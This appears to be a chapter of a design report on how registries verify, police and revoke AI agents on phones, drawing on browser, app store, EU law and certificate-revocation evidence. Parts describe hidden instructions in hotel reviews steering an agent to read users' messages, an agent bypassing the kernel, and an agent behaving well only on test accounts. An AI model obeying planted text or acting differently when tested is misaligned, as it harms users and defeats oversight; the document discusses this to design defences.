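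The format of the code also affects how often users accept a false one. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) tested eight ways of presenting a fingerprint, and the simulated attacker's success rate ranged from 6% to 72%. *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, with 1,047 participants, found that hexadecimal codes, which many security tools use, were more vulnerable to near matches than other formats.

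Strong motivation helps less than one might hope. In *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?*, Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to play whistleblowers who had to contact journalists through Signal without being caught by an authoritarian government. A red banner led them to three ways of checking a journalist's identity: comparing numbers, scanning a QR code, or asking the journalist to prove control of a known online account.

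The last method replaces the code with a name that the user may recognise. In a pilot, three of nine people missed the attack because of the name. After the researchers improved the interface, only one of the 18 participants missed it for that reason, but six missed it for other reasons. The samples are too small to rank the methods, but the study shows that people often fail to detect an impostor even when they have just read about the danger and a banner points them to the check.

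Mei would also have to compare the codes on a single phone. Häring and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people make errors when they switch between two apps on the same device, because they have to remember the code in between.

### The company name in the address bar

Browsers once displayed something close to a verified developer name. A company could buy an extended-validation (EV) certificate for its website from a certificate authority, which checked the company's legal identity. The browser then showed the company's legal name beside the web address, where the page could not alter it. A fake PayPal site was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in PayPal's name, so a careful visitor might notice that the name was missing.

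In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google tested whether visitors noticed. For two weeks in January 2019, Google's Chrome browser hid the EV name from 1% of users of its standard version and kept showing it to another 1%. Each group contained millions of browsers.

Hiding the name made almost no difference. Users submitted forms on 43.49% of visits to EV pages without the name and 43.45% with it. When Chrome offered to fill in saved card details, they accepted 55.91% of the time without the name and 55.52% with it. The only clear change was that people opened the information panel behind the indicator less often, on 0.02% of page loads, down from 0.25%. Some of the clicks when the name was shown may have been accidental, since the indicator was large.

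The experiment used real websites at their real addresses, so it was equivalent to testing a fake that differs from the real site only in the missing name. It does not show whether the name helps someone who already finds the address suspicious.

The researchers also surveyed 592 people in the United States, who saw a PayPal login page, and 650 in Britain, who saw one from the bank HSBC. Some versions showed the wrong country beside the company's name, as would happen if a fraudster registered a company of the same name abroad. This did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in. At most 8% of the American respondents in any version, and 5% of the British, mentioned something odd about the country. One wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

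A correct legal name can confuse people too. The certificate for the budgeting site Mint named its parent company, Intuit Inc., which a customer might not have recognised. Larkstay's agent would have the same problem if the company traded under a name other than its legal one.

Browser makers decided to stop showing the company name from a site's Extended Validation certificate in the address bar. Apple's Safari dropped the name in 2018. Chrome moved it into the information panel in September 2019, and Firefox planned to follow in October, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, said the indicator did not seem to make people act more safely, though it acknowledged that no single study proved it useless. In a proposal at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, a developer argued that browsers should treat security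 as normal and warn people when it is absent.

Thompson and colleagues also favour warnings that interrupt users over badges they have to notice. Aura already goes further for agents that try to join a session, because its kernel refuses any agent without a valid card. The evidence from browsers therefore supports relying on that refusal and expecting little from a badge.

### What the phone could show or check instead

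The main alternatives differ in how much they ask of Mei.

| Method | What Mei has to do | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint drawn by the agent | Find the correct code elsewhere and compare | Nothing, since a fake can copy it |
| Indicator drawn by the operating system | Notice it, and notice when it is missing | The phone has checked this agent's card and key |
| Verified developer name | Know which name to expect | The registry has checked a company of that name |
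| Registry lookup by hand | Open the real registry and search for the agent | A valid entry exists, though the agent on screen may not own it |
| Machine-only check | Nothing | The agent controls the key on a valid card |

An indicator from the operating system needs a trusted display area, a part of the screen that apps cannot draw in or imitate. Zou and colleagues note that phones lack one, so malicious apps can place invisible layers over genuine apps. Even if the phone blocked these layers, an app that fills the whole screen could draw a convincing copy of the indicator inside its own window. The phone would have to reserve a strip that no app can cover, or show the agent's identity when Mei presses a button that apps cannot intercept. A permanent strip would take up much-needed space on a small screen. Computerworld reported that mobile browsers usually left out the EV name for lack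 of space.

A trusted display area prevents forgery, but users may still ignore it. They ignored the EV name in the browser's address bar, even though that area was already outside the web page's control. Aura's kernel already pauses a payment to ask for Mei's approval, so the phone could include the verified name of the company behind the agent in that request, along with the hotel and the price. She might still approve without reading, but the name would appear when she is deciding whether to pay.

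This placement is untested, and user studies of identity displays for AI agents are hard to find. Related experiments vary other features. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), for example, had participants install an AI assistant for Reddit and varied whether it performed one function or three. It measured how much they trusted the assistant but did not vary the evidence of who had made it.

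Looking an agent up in the registry is tedious for a person but easy for software. *InterSAGE* lets anyone retrieve an agent's card by its identifier and verify the registry's signature. To do this by hand, Mei would first have to find the real registry, since a fake agent could link her to a fake one. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the lookup to software. Its registries publish a "trust card" for each agent with the fingerprint of the agent's certificate and a reference to a transparency log, a public record designed to expose later tampering. Another agent can then check the fingerprint against the log before it connects. A fingerprint works well here because software compares every character and gets the correct value from a source other than the agent.

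Some websites already make machine-only checks. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, in which a site checks the signature on an incoming request against a registered public key. The check identifies the sender, but it does not prove that a language model is involved, because an ordinary script can use the same identity.

A machine-only check also can't show whether the agent is the one Mei had in mind. Suppose a fraudster uses a shell company's papers to register an agent called "Larkstay Deals". Its card is valid, it controls the right key, and the phone would correctly report that it is registered. Mei could catch the mistake only if she knew that the real company uses a different name. The registry can catch it more easily, because it can compare each new name with existing names and have a person review close matches before issuing a card.

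## Deciding that an agent has broken its declared limits

A registry can refuse a card to a suspicious applicant, but once an agent is in use, the registry needs evidence of what the agent has done. Most of that evidence is on users' phones. Under Aura's registration rule, an agent that exceeds its declared limits loses its card. But Aura keeps the record of agents' actions in an encrypted database on the phone, and nothing leaves it unless the user agrees. Zou and colleagues don't specify a channel for reports, a standard of proof or an appeal process. The available evidence usually shows what an agent tried to do and seldom who was at fault, which is a good reason to suspend dangerous agents quickly but take longer to revoke them permanently.

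The rule does not cover misuse of permitted access, such as steering Mei towards hotels that pay a commission. It also mostly catches failed attempts, because the agent kernel, as long as it works, blocks any attempt by an agent to exceed its limits.

The exception is an agent that bypasses the kernel, for example with its own networking code. Zou and colleagues forbid this and prescribe "immediate isolation". However, the kernel cannot log traffic that doesn't pass through it, so another party would have to discover the bypass.

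### What could count as evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of blocked requests | The agent asked for something outside its manifest | Low, if the report leaves out the user and the task |
| Signed log from a phone | What happened before and after the request | High, because it includes the user's instructions |
| Complaint from a user | Harm within the limits, such as an unwanted booking | The user decides what to reveal |
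| The registry's own tests | How the agent behaves on test accounts | None for real users |
| Findings of outside researchers | Problems that the registry has missed | Low, if they use test accounts |

Aura logs the user's spoken or typed instructions, the system agent's plans, the app agents' responses and every sensitive operation. The kernel exports a signed summary of this log for a dispute. The summary can be the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash computed from the hashes of all the entries. Mei could then disclose one entry, and the registry could confirm that it belongs to the signed log without seeing the others.

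In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues have each agent sign its record with a key that the kernel protects, and chain the entries together with hashes. If someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match.

This signature stops people from inventing a log, but they can still stage the events in it. Aura also lets users delete individual sessions. Someone could instruct an agent to misbehave, delete the session containing the instruction and export the rest, and every remaining entry would be genuine.

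Mei also cannot easily report a violation anonymously. The exported summary includes her card's fingerprint, which the registry could use to identify her. Her phone could instead report only the agent's version and the refused permission, but the registry would then need some other way to tell whether a thousand reports came from many phones or just one.

The registry's own tests avoid these problems, but a dishonest agent may recognise a test account and behave well. According to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), automated tools keep checking apps after approval, looking for changes in function and scanning customer reviews for complaints. Staff then decide whether an app has broken the rules. An agent registry could do the same. It should also accept findings from outsiders, who spotted some of the misused certificates in the DigiCert breach.

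### One blocked request, four explanations

Suppose phones start to report that Larkstay's agent has tried to read text messages, which its manifest does not allow. Larkstay may be trying to steal bank codes. A programmer may have added a library that looks for booking confirmations in messages, without noticing that it needs a new permission. A hotel description may contain hidden instructions to read messages. Or the supplier of Larkstay's language model may have replaced it with one that looks for confirmation codes without being asked to.

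The kernel records the same refusal in all four cases, and no messages leave the phone. Aura's rule would revoke the card each time. Revocation would be reasonable for the theft, but the other three cases call for updating the library, taking down the hotel description, and testing or replacing the new model.

Comparing reports from many phones would help separate these causes. A bug should appear with a particular version, at the same step on every phone. Hidden instructions should affect only phones whose agents read that hotel's description. If the requests begin on a day when Larkstay released nothing, a changed model or outside tool is more likely. Deliberate theft is the hardest to identify, because a dishonest developer can make it look like a bug.

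InterSAGE's identity card helps narrow down the cause of a violation because it records the developer, code, operator and context separately. If, among copies of the same code, only those run by one travel agency misbehave, the agency's setup is probably the cause. Unlike Zhou's certificate, described earlier, the card does not record the language model, so it does not show when the model has changed.

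Because Aura's kernel has no access to the inside of an app agent's sandbox, the log may also contain the forbidden request without the hotel description that prompted it. Larkstay would have to supply that text, and it has an obvious interest in blaming somebody else. Showing that an agent made a forbidden request takes very little private data, but showing why may require Mei's instructions and everything the agent read.

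The registry can avoid some of this by looking at what the developer does next. If hidden text tricks an agent run by Larkstay, a hotel company, the agent has a security flaw. There is little reason to ban it if Larkstay fixes the flaw within a week of being told. If the same attack still works three months later, the agent is unsafe whatever Larkstay intended, and the registry can remove it without proving malice.

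### How a rival could get an agent removed

If attempts alone count as violations, a competitor of Larkstay can cause them. The competitor needs only a few minutes to post a hotel review with hidden instructions for agents to read the user's messages. Larkstay's agent follows the instructions, the kernel blocks the request, and phones report a violation. The reports are true and come from many unconnected users, so the registry cannot dismiss them as fabricated.

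Something similar may have happened to Telegram in August 2026, when Apple removed the messaging app from its App Store without announcement (Gachie, *Apple briefly removes Telegram from App store over child abuse content*, 2026). Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said that a user had planted illegal pornographic content in a public chat and that Apple acted before contacting the company (PPC Land, *Apple briefly drops Telegram from App Store after planted illegal content*). Apple said that an investigation had found material that broke its rules on child sexual abuse, and that it restored the app after Telegram promptly removed the material (Bernama, *Apple Temporarily Removes Telegram From App Store*, 2026).

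Both accounts agree that the content was there. They differ over how much it should count against Telegram, and only Durov's describes it as planted. Telegram was back within hours, and people who already had the app could keep using it. A revoked agent would stop working for existing users too, so a provoked violation would do more damage under Aura's rule.

A registry could make this attack less rewarding by asking what the agent had read before it made the request, and by letting the developer try to reproduce the problem. Counting affected phones would not help, because a review of a popular hotel reaches many of them.

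### Why most of the accused could be innocent

A registry may have far more agents than its staff can watch, which makes automatic revocation look attractive. Suppose a registry has 100,000 agents, 500 of them malicious. An automated test catches 95% of the malicious agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 500 | 475 |
| Honest | 99,500 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,470 |

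The test sounds accurate, yet only 32% of the agents it flags are malicious. In general, if a share *p* of agents is malicious, the test catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest ones, then

share of flagged agents that are malicious = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Honest agents outnumber malicious ones by 199 to 1 here, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. To make 90% of flags correct without catching fewer malicious agents, the registry would have to reduce *f*, the share of honest agents it wrongly flags, from 1% to about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

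Repeated testing makes this worse. If the registry ran the test every month and the errors were independent, about 11% of honest agents would trigger at least one false alarm within a year, and under automatic revocation they would all lose their cards.

A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. With the same accuracy and fully independent errors, it would also flag about 451 of the malicious agents and only 10 of the honest ones. In practice, two scanners may well flag the same unusual but harmless agent. Having people review the 1,470 flagged agents instead would take about 37 working weeks at an hour each, which is manageable for a large registry but slow for one person.

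The kernel checks each request against the list in the agent's manifest, so it should almost never be wrong about whether a request fell outside it. Errors arise when the registry infers from a refusal that the agent is malicious. Automatic blocking can therefore be very reliable even where automatic revocation would punish many honest developers.

### How app stores decide

App stores have made similar decisions for years. A developer can appeal a decision by Apple's staff, and one who has lost an account can ask the company's App Review Board to restore it.

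Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 166,899 removed apps and 193,035 terminated developer accounts. Nearly all of the account terminations were for fraud, and 72,271 of the apps were removed as part of an ongoing effort to clear out outdated apps. Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps before publication in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, but did not give worldwide figures for appeals.

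| Decisions that someone contested | Period | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, app removals, worldwide | 2025 | 26,305 | 423 (1.6%) |
| Apple, developer accounts, worldwide | 2025 | 10,127 | 499 (4.9%) |
| Apple, removals and reduced visibility, EU | Jan–Jun 2026 | 828 | 268 (32%), 32 of them in part |
| Apple, accounts, EU | Jan–Jun 2026 | 370 | 8 (2.2%) |
| Google Play, EU | Jan–Jun 2025 | 24,692 | 7,179 (29%) |

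Apple's EU figures come from PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, which summarises Apple's latest filing. Google's figures come from its *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) and exclude 8,276 complaints that ended without a decision.

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Apple's EU complaints cover customer reviews and advertisements as well as apps, and Google's come from users as well as developers. Apple says its worldwide rates are low because most of the contested removals involved fraud or illegality.

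The reversals also don't measure how often the stores are wrong. Google reversed under 1% of its automated actions against apps after appeals by EU developers, compared with the 29% in the table. But the 1% is a share of all those actions, including the ones nobody contested, and some honest developers give up without appealing. The stores also judge the appeals against their own decisions. Apple declines to publish error rates for its detection software, arguing that they do not apply when people make the final decision. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* describes growing complaints from developers about the lack of published error rates.

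In 2024, Apple removed 82,509 apps and restored 421 after 26,224 appeals, according to AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*. Removals doubled in 2025, but the numbers of appeals and restorations barely changed. The clear-out of outdated apps may explain part of this, since fewer developers would appeal the removal of an app they had abandoned.

The most useful lesson for an agent registry is that a mistaken decision can last for weeks. Apple took a median of 503 hours, about three weeks, to decide EU complaints about suspended or terminated accounts. A small company could lose many of its customers in that time.

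### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a service that removes someone's content or closes their account for breaking its rules to give clear and specific reasons. The service must state the facts, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how to contest the decision. This requirement does not apply to deceptive commercial content in high volumes, such as spam.

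Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform cannot leave it to software alone. Under Article 21, a complainant can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body cannot impose a binding settlement. Small platform companies are generally exempt from both articles.

People used complaint systems to contest 165 million platform decisions in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms overturned about 30% of them, as Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Outside bodies have reviewed little more than 1,800 cases. Nobody took a complaint about Apple's App Store to an outside body in the first half of 2026.

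A store that offers agents to the public would probably have all these duties. A registry that only signs cards and leaves others to offer the agents might not, because the DSA's rules on complaints apply to platforms that spread information to the public. A registry could therefore cut off a developer's whole business while having fewer legal duties than the store that lists the agent.

An older law, the platform-to-business regulation of 2019, generally requires platforms to give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before they stop serving it altogether. The notice period does not apply if the business has repeatedly broken the rules or if the law requires faster action. Larger platforms must also run a complaint system for businesses. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025. Apple upheld its decision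 in 43 of them and took about four days on average.

This regulation still applies, but it may soon be repealed. The European Commission proposed the repeal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. A compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still included the repeal in June 2026. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must settle the final text with the European Parliament before the law changes.

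Repealing the P2B Regulation would be awkward because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, uses definitions from it, as Göhsl points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026). A paper in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen (official publications) argues for keeping several of the regulation's protections, including notice before termination, particularly for smaller businesses. An agent registry would do well to require such notice itself, since the law may soon stop requiring it.

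Google has offered Britain's competition regulator a commitment not to treat developers worse for complaining or appealing. A registry needs to make the same promise, because a developer who depends on one body for every card may otherwise be afraid to challenge it.

### Suspending first and deciding later

Most registry proposals cover how to withdraw a credential in much more detail than when to withdraw it. *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), describes a public directory of agents whose registration authority can revoke an agent's certificate. Their example is a stolen key, which is a fairly easy case because the certificate is unsafe whoever was at fault. In their design, agents also renew their registration periodically, and the authority checks at each renewal that they still comply with its policies, which gives the registry a regular occasion to deal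 with minor problems.

For misbehaviour, a registry could use a ladder of sanctions:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A few blocked requests and no harm | Send the developer the evidence and a deadline for a fix |
| The same problem after the deadline | Issue a new card without the riskiest permissions |
| Credible signs of serious harm in progress | Suspend the agent at once and have a person review the case |
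| A confirmed serious violation, or repeated failure to fix one | Revoke the agent's cards |
| Proof of deliberate abuse | Ban the developer |

Apple already gives some developers a chance to correct violations before it terminates their accounts. In the year to July 2024, it let three developers it had marked for termination stay after they submitted improvement plans, and its review team then checked that they followed those plans. In an earlier case, it gave a developer two months to resolve repeated violations and complaints about fraud. However, Apple terminates the accounts of developers who frequently supply plainly illegal content instead of suspending them.

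The second step suits agents particularly well because a registry can shrink an agent's capability boundary, whereas an app store usually has to either keep an app or remove it. If Larkstay's agent has a problem with payments, the registry could withdraw `payment.start` and still let the agent search for rooms. Mei would have to pay on the hotel's website for a while, but that is much better than losing the agent.

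Immediate suspension is harder to justify because it hurts honest developers before anyone has heard their side. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of waiting. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is malicious, *H* the harm a malicious agent would do each day, and *L* the daily loss to an honest developer and its users from a suspension. Suspending the agent during the review makes sense when

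q × H > (1 − q) × L

With the test in the illustration, *q* is 0.32, so the daily harm has to be a little more than twice the daily loss to justify suspension. If a payment agent could steal $20,000 a day and suspending an honest one would cost $2,000 a day, the registry should suspend it immediately, even though the agent is probably honest. A flagged calculator with no access to the network or private data can do almost no harm, so it can keep running while someone investigates.

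*H* should include only harm that the agent can still do. If the kernel has blocked an agent's attempt to read messages, and the agent has no other useful permissions, leaving it active risks little harm. But if the agent can also make payments, the blocked attempt suggests that it might misuse them.

A quick review matters as much as a good rule for suspension. An honest developer who loses $2,000 a day while suspended would lose $4,000 in a two-day review, but $42,000 if the registry took Apple's median of three weeks. When the registry suspends an agent, it should send the developer its reasons, the relevant log entries and the version number, so that the developer can start looking for the fault straight away. A different person should handle any appeal. The suspension should end after a fixed period unless a reviewer renews it with reasons, because otherwise it can become permanent just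 because nobody reviewed the case.

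## Revoking an agent or a developer

When the registry revokes Larkstay's agent, nothing changes on Mei's phone until the phone receives the revocation data. Aura's kernel accepts that data only if its signature chains back to the registry's root key, but Zou and colleagues don't specify how or how soon the data reaches a phone. Browsers and operating systems already use several delivery methods, most of which could reach a connected phone within an hour. In practice, slow detection and devices that proceed when a revocation check gets no response have weakened revocation more than slow delivery has.

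### What the registry can revoke

| What the registry revokes | What stops working | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One installation | One user's copy of the agent | That user |
| One version | Every copy of that version | Users who have no safe version to switch to |
| One agent | Every copy of every version | All its users and the developer |
| One developer | All of the developer's agents | Users of the developer's harmless agents too |
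| A registry signing key | Every card signed with that key | Potentially every user and developer |

Revoking a single installation is appropriate when a phone is stolen. Revoking a single version is difficult in Aura, because an agent's card can stay the same when the agent is updated. InterSAGE's cards include a hash of the code, so the registry could block a faulty version 3.2 and leave 3.1 running.

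Revoking a whole agent means cancelling many cards. If a million people had installed Larkstay's agent and each card had a 16-byte identifier, the list of revoked cards would grow by 16 megabytes. A single entry for "any card for this app from this developer" would take a few dozen bytes. The kernel could match such an entry if it could read the developer and app parts of a card's identifier separately.

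Revoking a developer's certificate can disable more than the offending app. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had used to distribute a data-collecting app to the public, against Apple's rules. Facebook had signed its internal iPhone apps with the same certificate, so its employees couldn't use those apps until Apple restored access the next day.

Proposals also differ in who can order a revocation. In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues let the agent's operator or the registry's administrator revoke a card, but not the developer. If Larkstay found a dangerous flaw in an agent that a travel agency runs, it would have to ask the agency or the administrator to revoke the card. *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026), an individual draft by Singla submitted to the IETF, gives the power to the person or company on whose authority the agent acts, and to any agent above that agent in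 the chain of delegation. They can also withdraw a single permission. The registry itself issues revocations only in routine cases, such as when a parent agent has lost its credential, so under these rules it could not revoke an agent for misbehaviour.

Theft of the registry's root key is the worst case, because the thief could approve fake agents, cancel genuine ones, and publish revocation lists that omit the fakes. InterSAGE relies on outside safeguards, such as secure hardware, to guard against this. A registry can reduce the risk by keeping the root key offline and using it only to certify separate working keys, one for cards and another for revocation lists. If someone steals a working key, the registry can replace it without updating the root key on every phone.

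An expired certificate can disable legitimate software even when nobody has attacked the system. In May 2019, Mozilla let an intermediate certificate for signing Firefox extensions expire, and Firefox disabled nearly all of its users' extensions.

### Four ways to deliver a revocation

The simplest method is a revocation list. The registry adds the cancelled card's identifier to the list, gives the new version a sequence number and an expiry time, signs it and copies it to servers around the world. Phones download the list, check the signature and compare the list with the cards they hold. The sequence number lets a phone reject an older list, and the expiry time stops an attacker from supplying the same list indefinitely. Under Singla's IETF draft, the registry must update the list within 15 minutes of a revocation, and each list expires after at most 15 minutes.

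With an online status query, the phone sends the card's identifier to the registry just before it uses the agent. The registry returns a signed answer, and the phone checks the signature and the time. This is quick, but it reveals to the registry which agent each person uses and when.

It can also create a lot of traffic. Suppose 10 million devices have 20 agents each and check every agent once an hour:

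10,000,000 × 20 × 24 = 4.8 billion queries a day

The registry would receive about 56,000 status queries a second. This is feasible, since Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates, handled more than 140,000 a second at its peak in 2025. Checking all 20 of a phone's agents in one message would cut the load to about 2,800 messages a second, but would reveal each phone's full list of agents to the registry.

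A compact status list tracks cards by position instead of by identifier. When the registry issues a card, it includes the address of a list and the card's position on it. The list is a row of bits in which 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. The phone downloads the list, checks its signature and reads the bit at the card's position. Using two bits per card leaves room for a third state, "suspended". Ardur's project specification uses this state for a credential that a verifier must refuse until a later check shows that it is valid again. This would suit a registry that suspends an agent while it investigates.

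A list with one bit for each of the 200 million cards in the example would take up 25 megabytes. If the registry had revoked one card in a thousand, ideal compression could reduce this to about 285 kilobytes. The registry could also divide the cards into 200 lists of a million each, keeping all of a phone's cards on the same list. Each phone would then download one small file, and the registry would learn only that the phone was one of about 50,000.

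Short-lived cards need no list. Each card expires after, say, a day, and the phone requests a new one before it does. The registry revokes the agent by refusing to renew the card. In the example, daily renewal would require about 2,300 new signatures a second, and hourly renewal 56,000. Unlike a list, a renewed card is different for every phone, so outside servers cannot just hand out copies. The phone also needs a trustworthy clock, because someone could keep using an expired card by setting the clock back.

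| Method | Longest delay after the registry acts | Work for the registry | What the registry learns | If the phone is offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Time until the next download | Low | Very little | Works until the list expires |
| Online query | Seconds, if the phone asks at every use | High | Which agents a person uses, and when | No answer |
| Compact status list | Time until the next download | Low | Which group the phone belongs to | Works until the list expires |
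| Short-lived card | Remaining life of the card | High | Which agents a person keeps | Works until the card expires |

The delays assume that the phone rejects expired data.

The registry can also push an urgent notice to phones. Singla's IETF draft requires a registry that offers this to make its first delivery attempt within five seconds. A phone that is off will miss the notice, so the draft keeps the list as well.

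For phones, it makes most sense to combine a compact list, which could cover ordinary requests, with an online query before a payment or another serious action. Singla similarly uses a recent list for low-risk requests and requires a fresh answer every time for higher-risk ones. Copies of the registry must synchronise within 45 seconds, and the whole process may take no more than 60 seconds.

### The exposure window

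The time during which a harmful agent can operate has three parts:

exposure = detection time + decision time + delivery time

Detecting an attack can take much longer than delivering the revocation, as happened at Cyberhaven, a data-security company. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee into giving them access to the company's Chrome Web Store account and published a malicious version of its browser extension. Cyberhaven says the malicious code was active from 01:32 on 25 December until 02:50 the next day (UTC). Staff discovered it at 23:54 on 25 December and removed the package within an hour. Detection took more than 22 of the 25 hours, so instant delivery of the revocation would have shortened the attack by at most three hours.

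Delays in code signing have been much longer. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) combined seven datasets on Windows certificates and malware to follow revocation from discovery to the user's computer. Certificate authorities took more than five months on average to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared. Many authorities never act. As noted earlier, Zhao and colleagues examined malware-signing certificates and found that authorities had revoked fewer than a fifth of them.

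Even a prompt revocation can fail if it has the wrong date. Windows lets programs signed before the revocation date keep working, so revoking a key stolen in June does not disable software that its owner signed in January. Kim and colleagues found that certificate authorities sometimes chose a date that was too late, so malware signed before that date kept a valid signature. An agent registry would also have to choose a date if someone stole Larkstay's developer key. It would have to determine which manifests the thief had signed, or withdraw all the doubtful ones and make Larkstay submit them again.

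Fast delivery of a revocation matters more for agents that can spend money. If a payment agent steals $20,000 a day, every hour of delay costs about $830. An attacker who notices the investigation may also hurry to take as much as possible before the revocation arrives.

### How the web gave up online checks

Browsers used to ask certificate authorities whether a website's certificate was still valid, but they usually accepted the certificate if no answer came. An attacker who could intercept a person's connection to a bank could usually block the query as well. Google turned off these routine checks in Chrome in 2012. Its engineer Adam Langley cited both this weakness and the delay, as a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds.

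Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) measured the consequences in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. They collected certificates from repeated internet scans and tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Authorities had revoked about 8% of the unexpired certificates, many of them after a software flaw called Heartbleed exposed websites' private keys in 2014. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation. Chrome's own short list of urgent cases covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

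Let's Encrypt shut down its online status service in August 2025, mainly because the queries revealed which websites people were visiting, and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. In the same year, Mozilla introduced a system in Firefox that compresses the revocations from all the major authorities into a file small enough for every desktop browser to store. Each browser downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average and can check a certificate without sending a query or waiting for an answer.

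The CA/Browser Forum also voted in 2025 to reduce the maximum life of website certificates in stages to 47 days by March 2029, and Let's Encrypt offers certificates that last about six days. The web's experience supports using lists and short-lived cards for everyday use in an agent registry. Online queries make more sense before a payment, when a short delay hardly matters and the phone can refuse to continue without an answer.

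### Extensions that outlast their removal

Removing a program from a store does not always remove it from people's devices. Chrome automatically disables an extension that Google marks as malware, but when Google removes one from the store for another policy violation, Chrome may only prompt the user to review it.

In December 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a group it called ShadyPanda had run ordinary browser extensions for years before using updates to make some of them malicious. Five of these, with about 300,000 users in total, contacted a server every hour for new code to run. Koi Security warned that copies already installed remained dangerous after the stores removed the extensions.

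Aura would handle this better, provided that the revocation reaches the phone, because its kernel refuses an agent whose card the registry has revoked. However, the agent's program may still be on the phone, with whatever permissions Android gave it as an ordinary app. Unless the phone's maker also disables the app, the agent could continue to read the user's location.

### When the phone cannot reach the registry

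If a phone's revocation list has expired and the phone cannot download a new one, the kernel could keep accepting agents (failing open) or refuse them all (failing closed).

The main argument for letting agents keep running when a phone cannot reach the registry is that an outage is much more likely than the revocation of any particular agent. A registry that was available 99.9% of the time would still be unreachable for almost nine hours a year. If phones failed closed immediately, each outage would disable every agent on millions of phones, and an attacker could cause the same disruption by taking the registry offline.

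When people opened apps on a Mac, macOS contacted an Apple server to check the developers' certificates. In November 2020, the server slowed down on the day Apple released a new version of macOS, and apps around the world took minutes to open or did not open at all. Macs without an internet connection skipped the check and worked normally, but the designers had not planned for a server that responded very slowly.

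The argument for stopping is that attackers can cause the outage themselves. If a criminal controls the Wi-Fi in Mei's hotel, they can block access to the registry while leaving the rest of the internet available. A phone that fails open would then keep accepting a revoked agent during an attack, when revocation matters most.

Some designs let the operator choose whether to accept or refuse requests once the revocation list has expired. Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the documentation for a small agent-identity project, describes both settings. Under Singla's stricter IETF draft, the system refuses even low-risk requests after the list expires. If each list is valid for 15 minutes, a 20-minute outage could therefore stop every agent.

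A phone could avoid both extremes by setting a different age limit on revocation data for each kind of action. It might accept day-old data when an agent searches for hotels, hour-old data when the agent reads contacts, and only a fresh answer when the agent makes a payment. A phone with no connection can accept older data, because an agent on it cannot send data or money until the connection returns. The phone should then update its revocation data before it lets the agent use the network.

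These limits should also have a maximum. If a phone cannot reach the registry for two weeks while other internet services work normally, someone may be blocking the connection. The kernel should then suspend outside agents and tell the user why. Basic functions such as emergency calls should not depend on the registry.

### Agents created by other agents

Larkstay's agent might create a temporary child agent to find a taxi from the station. In *InterSAGE*, the parent agent requests a card for the child. The kernel verifies the parent's card, then checks that the child's permissions fall within the parent's and that the chain of delegation is not too long. The child's card cannot outlast the parent's.

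To verify a child agent, another agent's kernel follows the chain of cards back to the registry's root key. If the registry has revoked the parent, this check fails for the child and for every agent below it. This cascading revocation lets the registry revoke the parent and all its descendants without finding each one.

Revoking a parent agent can instantly invalidate its child only in the registry's own records, though Zou and colleagues describe the effect as instant. A kernel on another machine that stored the parent's card earlier will keep accepting the child until it receives an update. Zou and colleagues propose notifying such kernels but leave large-scale testing to later work. Singla's rules require the registry to revoke an agent's descendants within 15 seconds if the person revoking the agent asks for them to be included.

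In another design, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) calls heartbeat-bound credentials, the child must regularly prove that its parent is still active. If it had to do this every five minutes, it could keep running for up to about five minutes after its parent was revoked, provided the clocks were accurate and nobody had stolen the parent's key. The disadvantage is that a brief network failure could stop a harmless child in the middle of its work.

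Cascading revocation is harder when an agent works for more than one parent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. If the registry revokes the scheduling agent and cancels the task agent's credential, the legitimate billing work stops too. If it leaves the credential valid, the task agent may continue the scheduling work. *VERA* proposes revoking the link between two agents instead of the credential of either one. InterSAGE mostly avoids the problem by giving each child a single parent, but then two parents cannot share a child.

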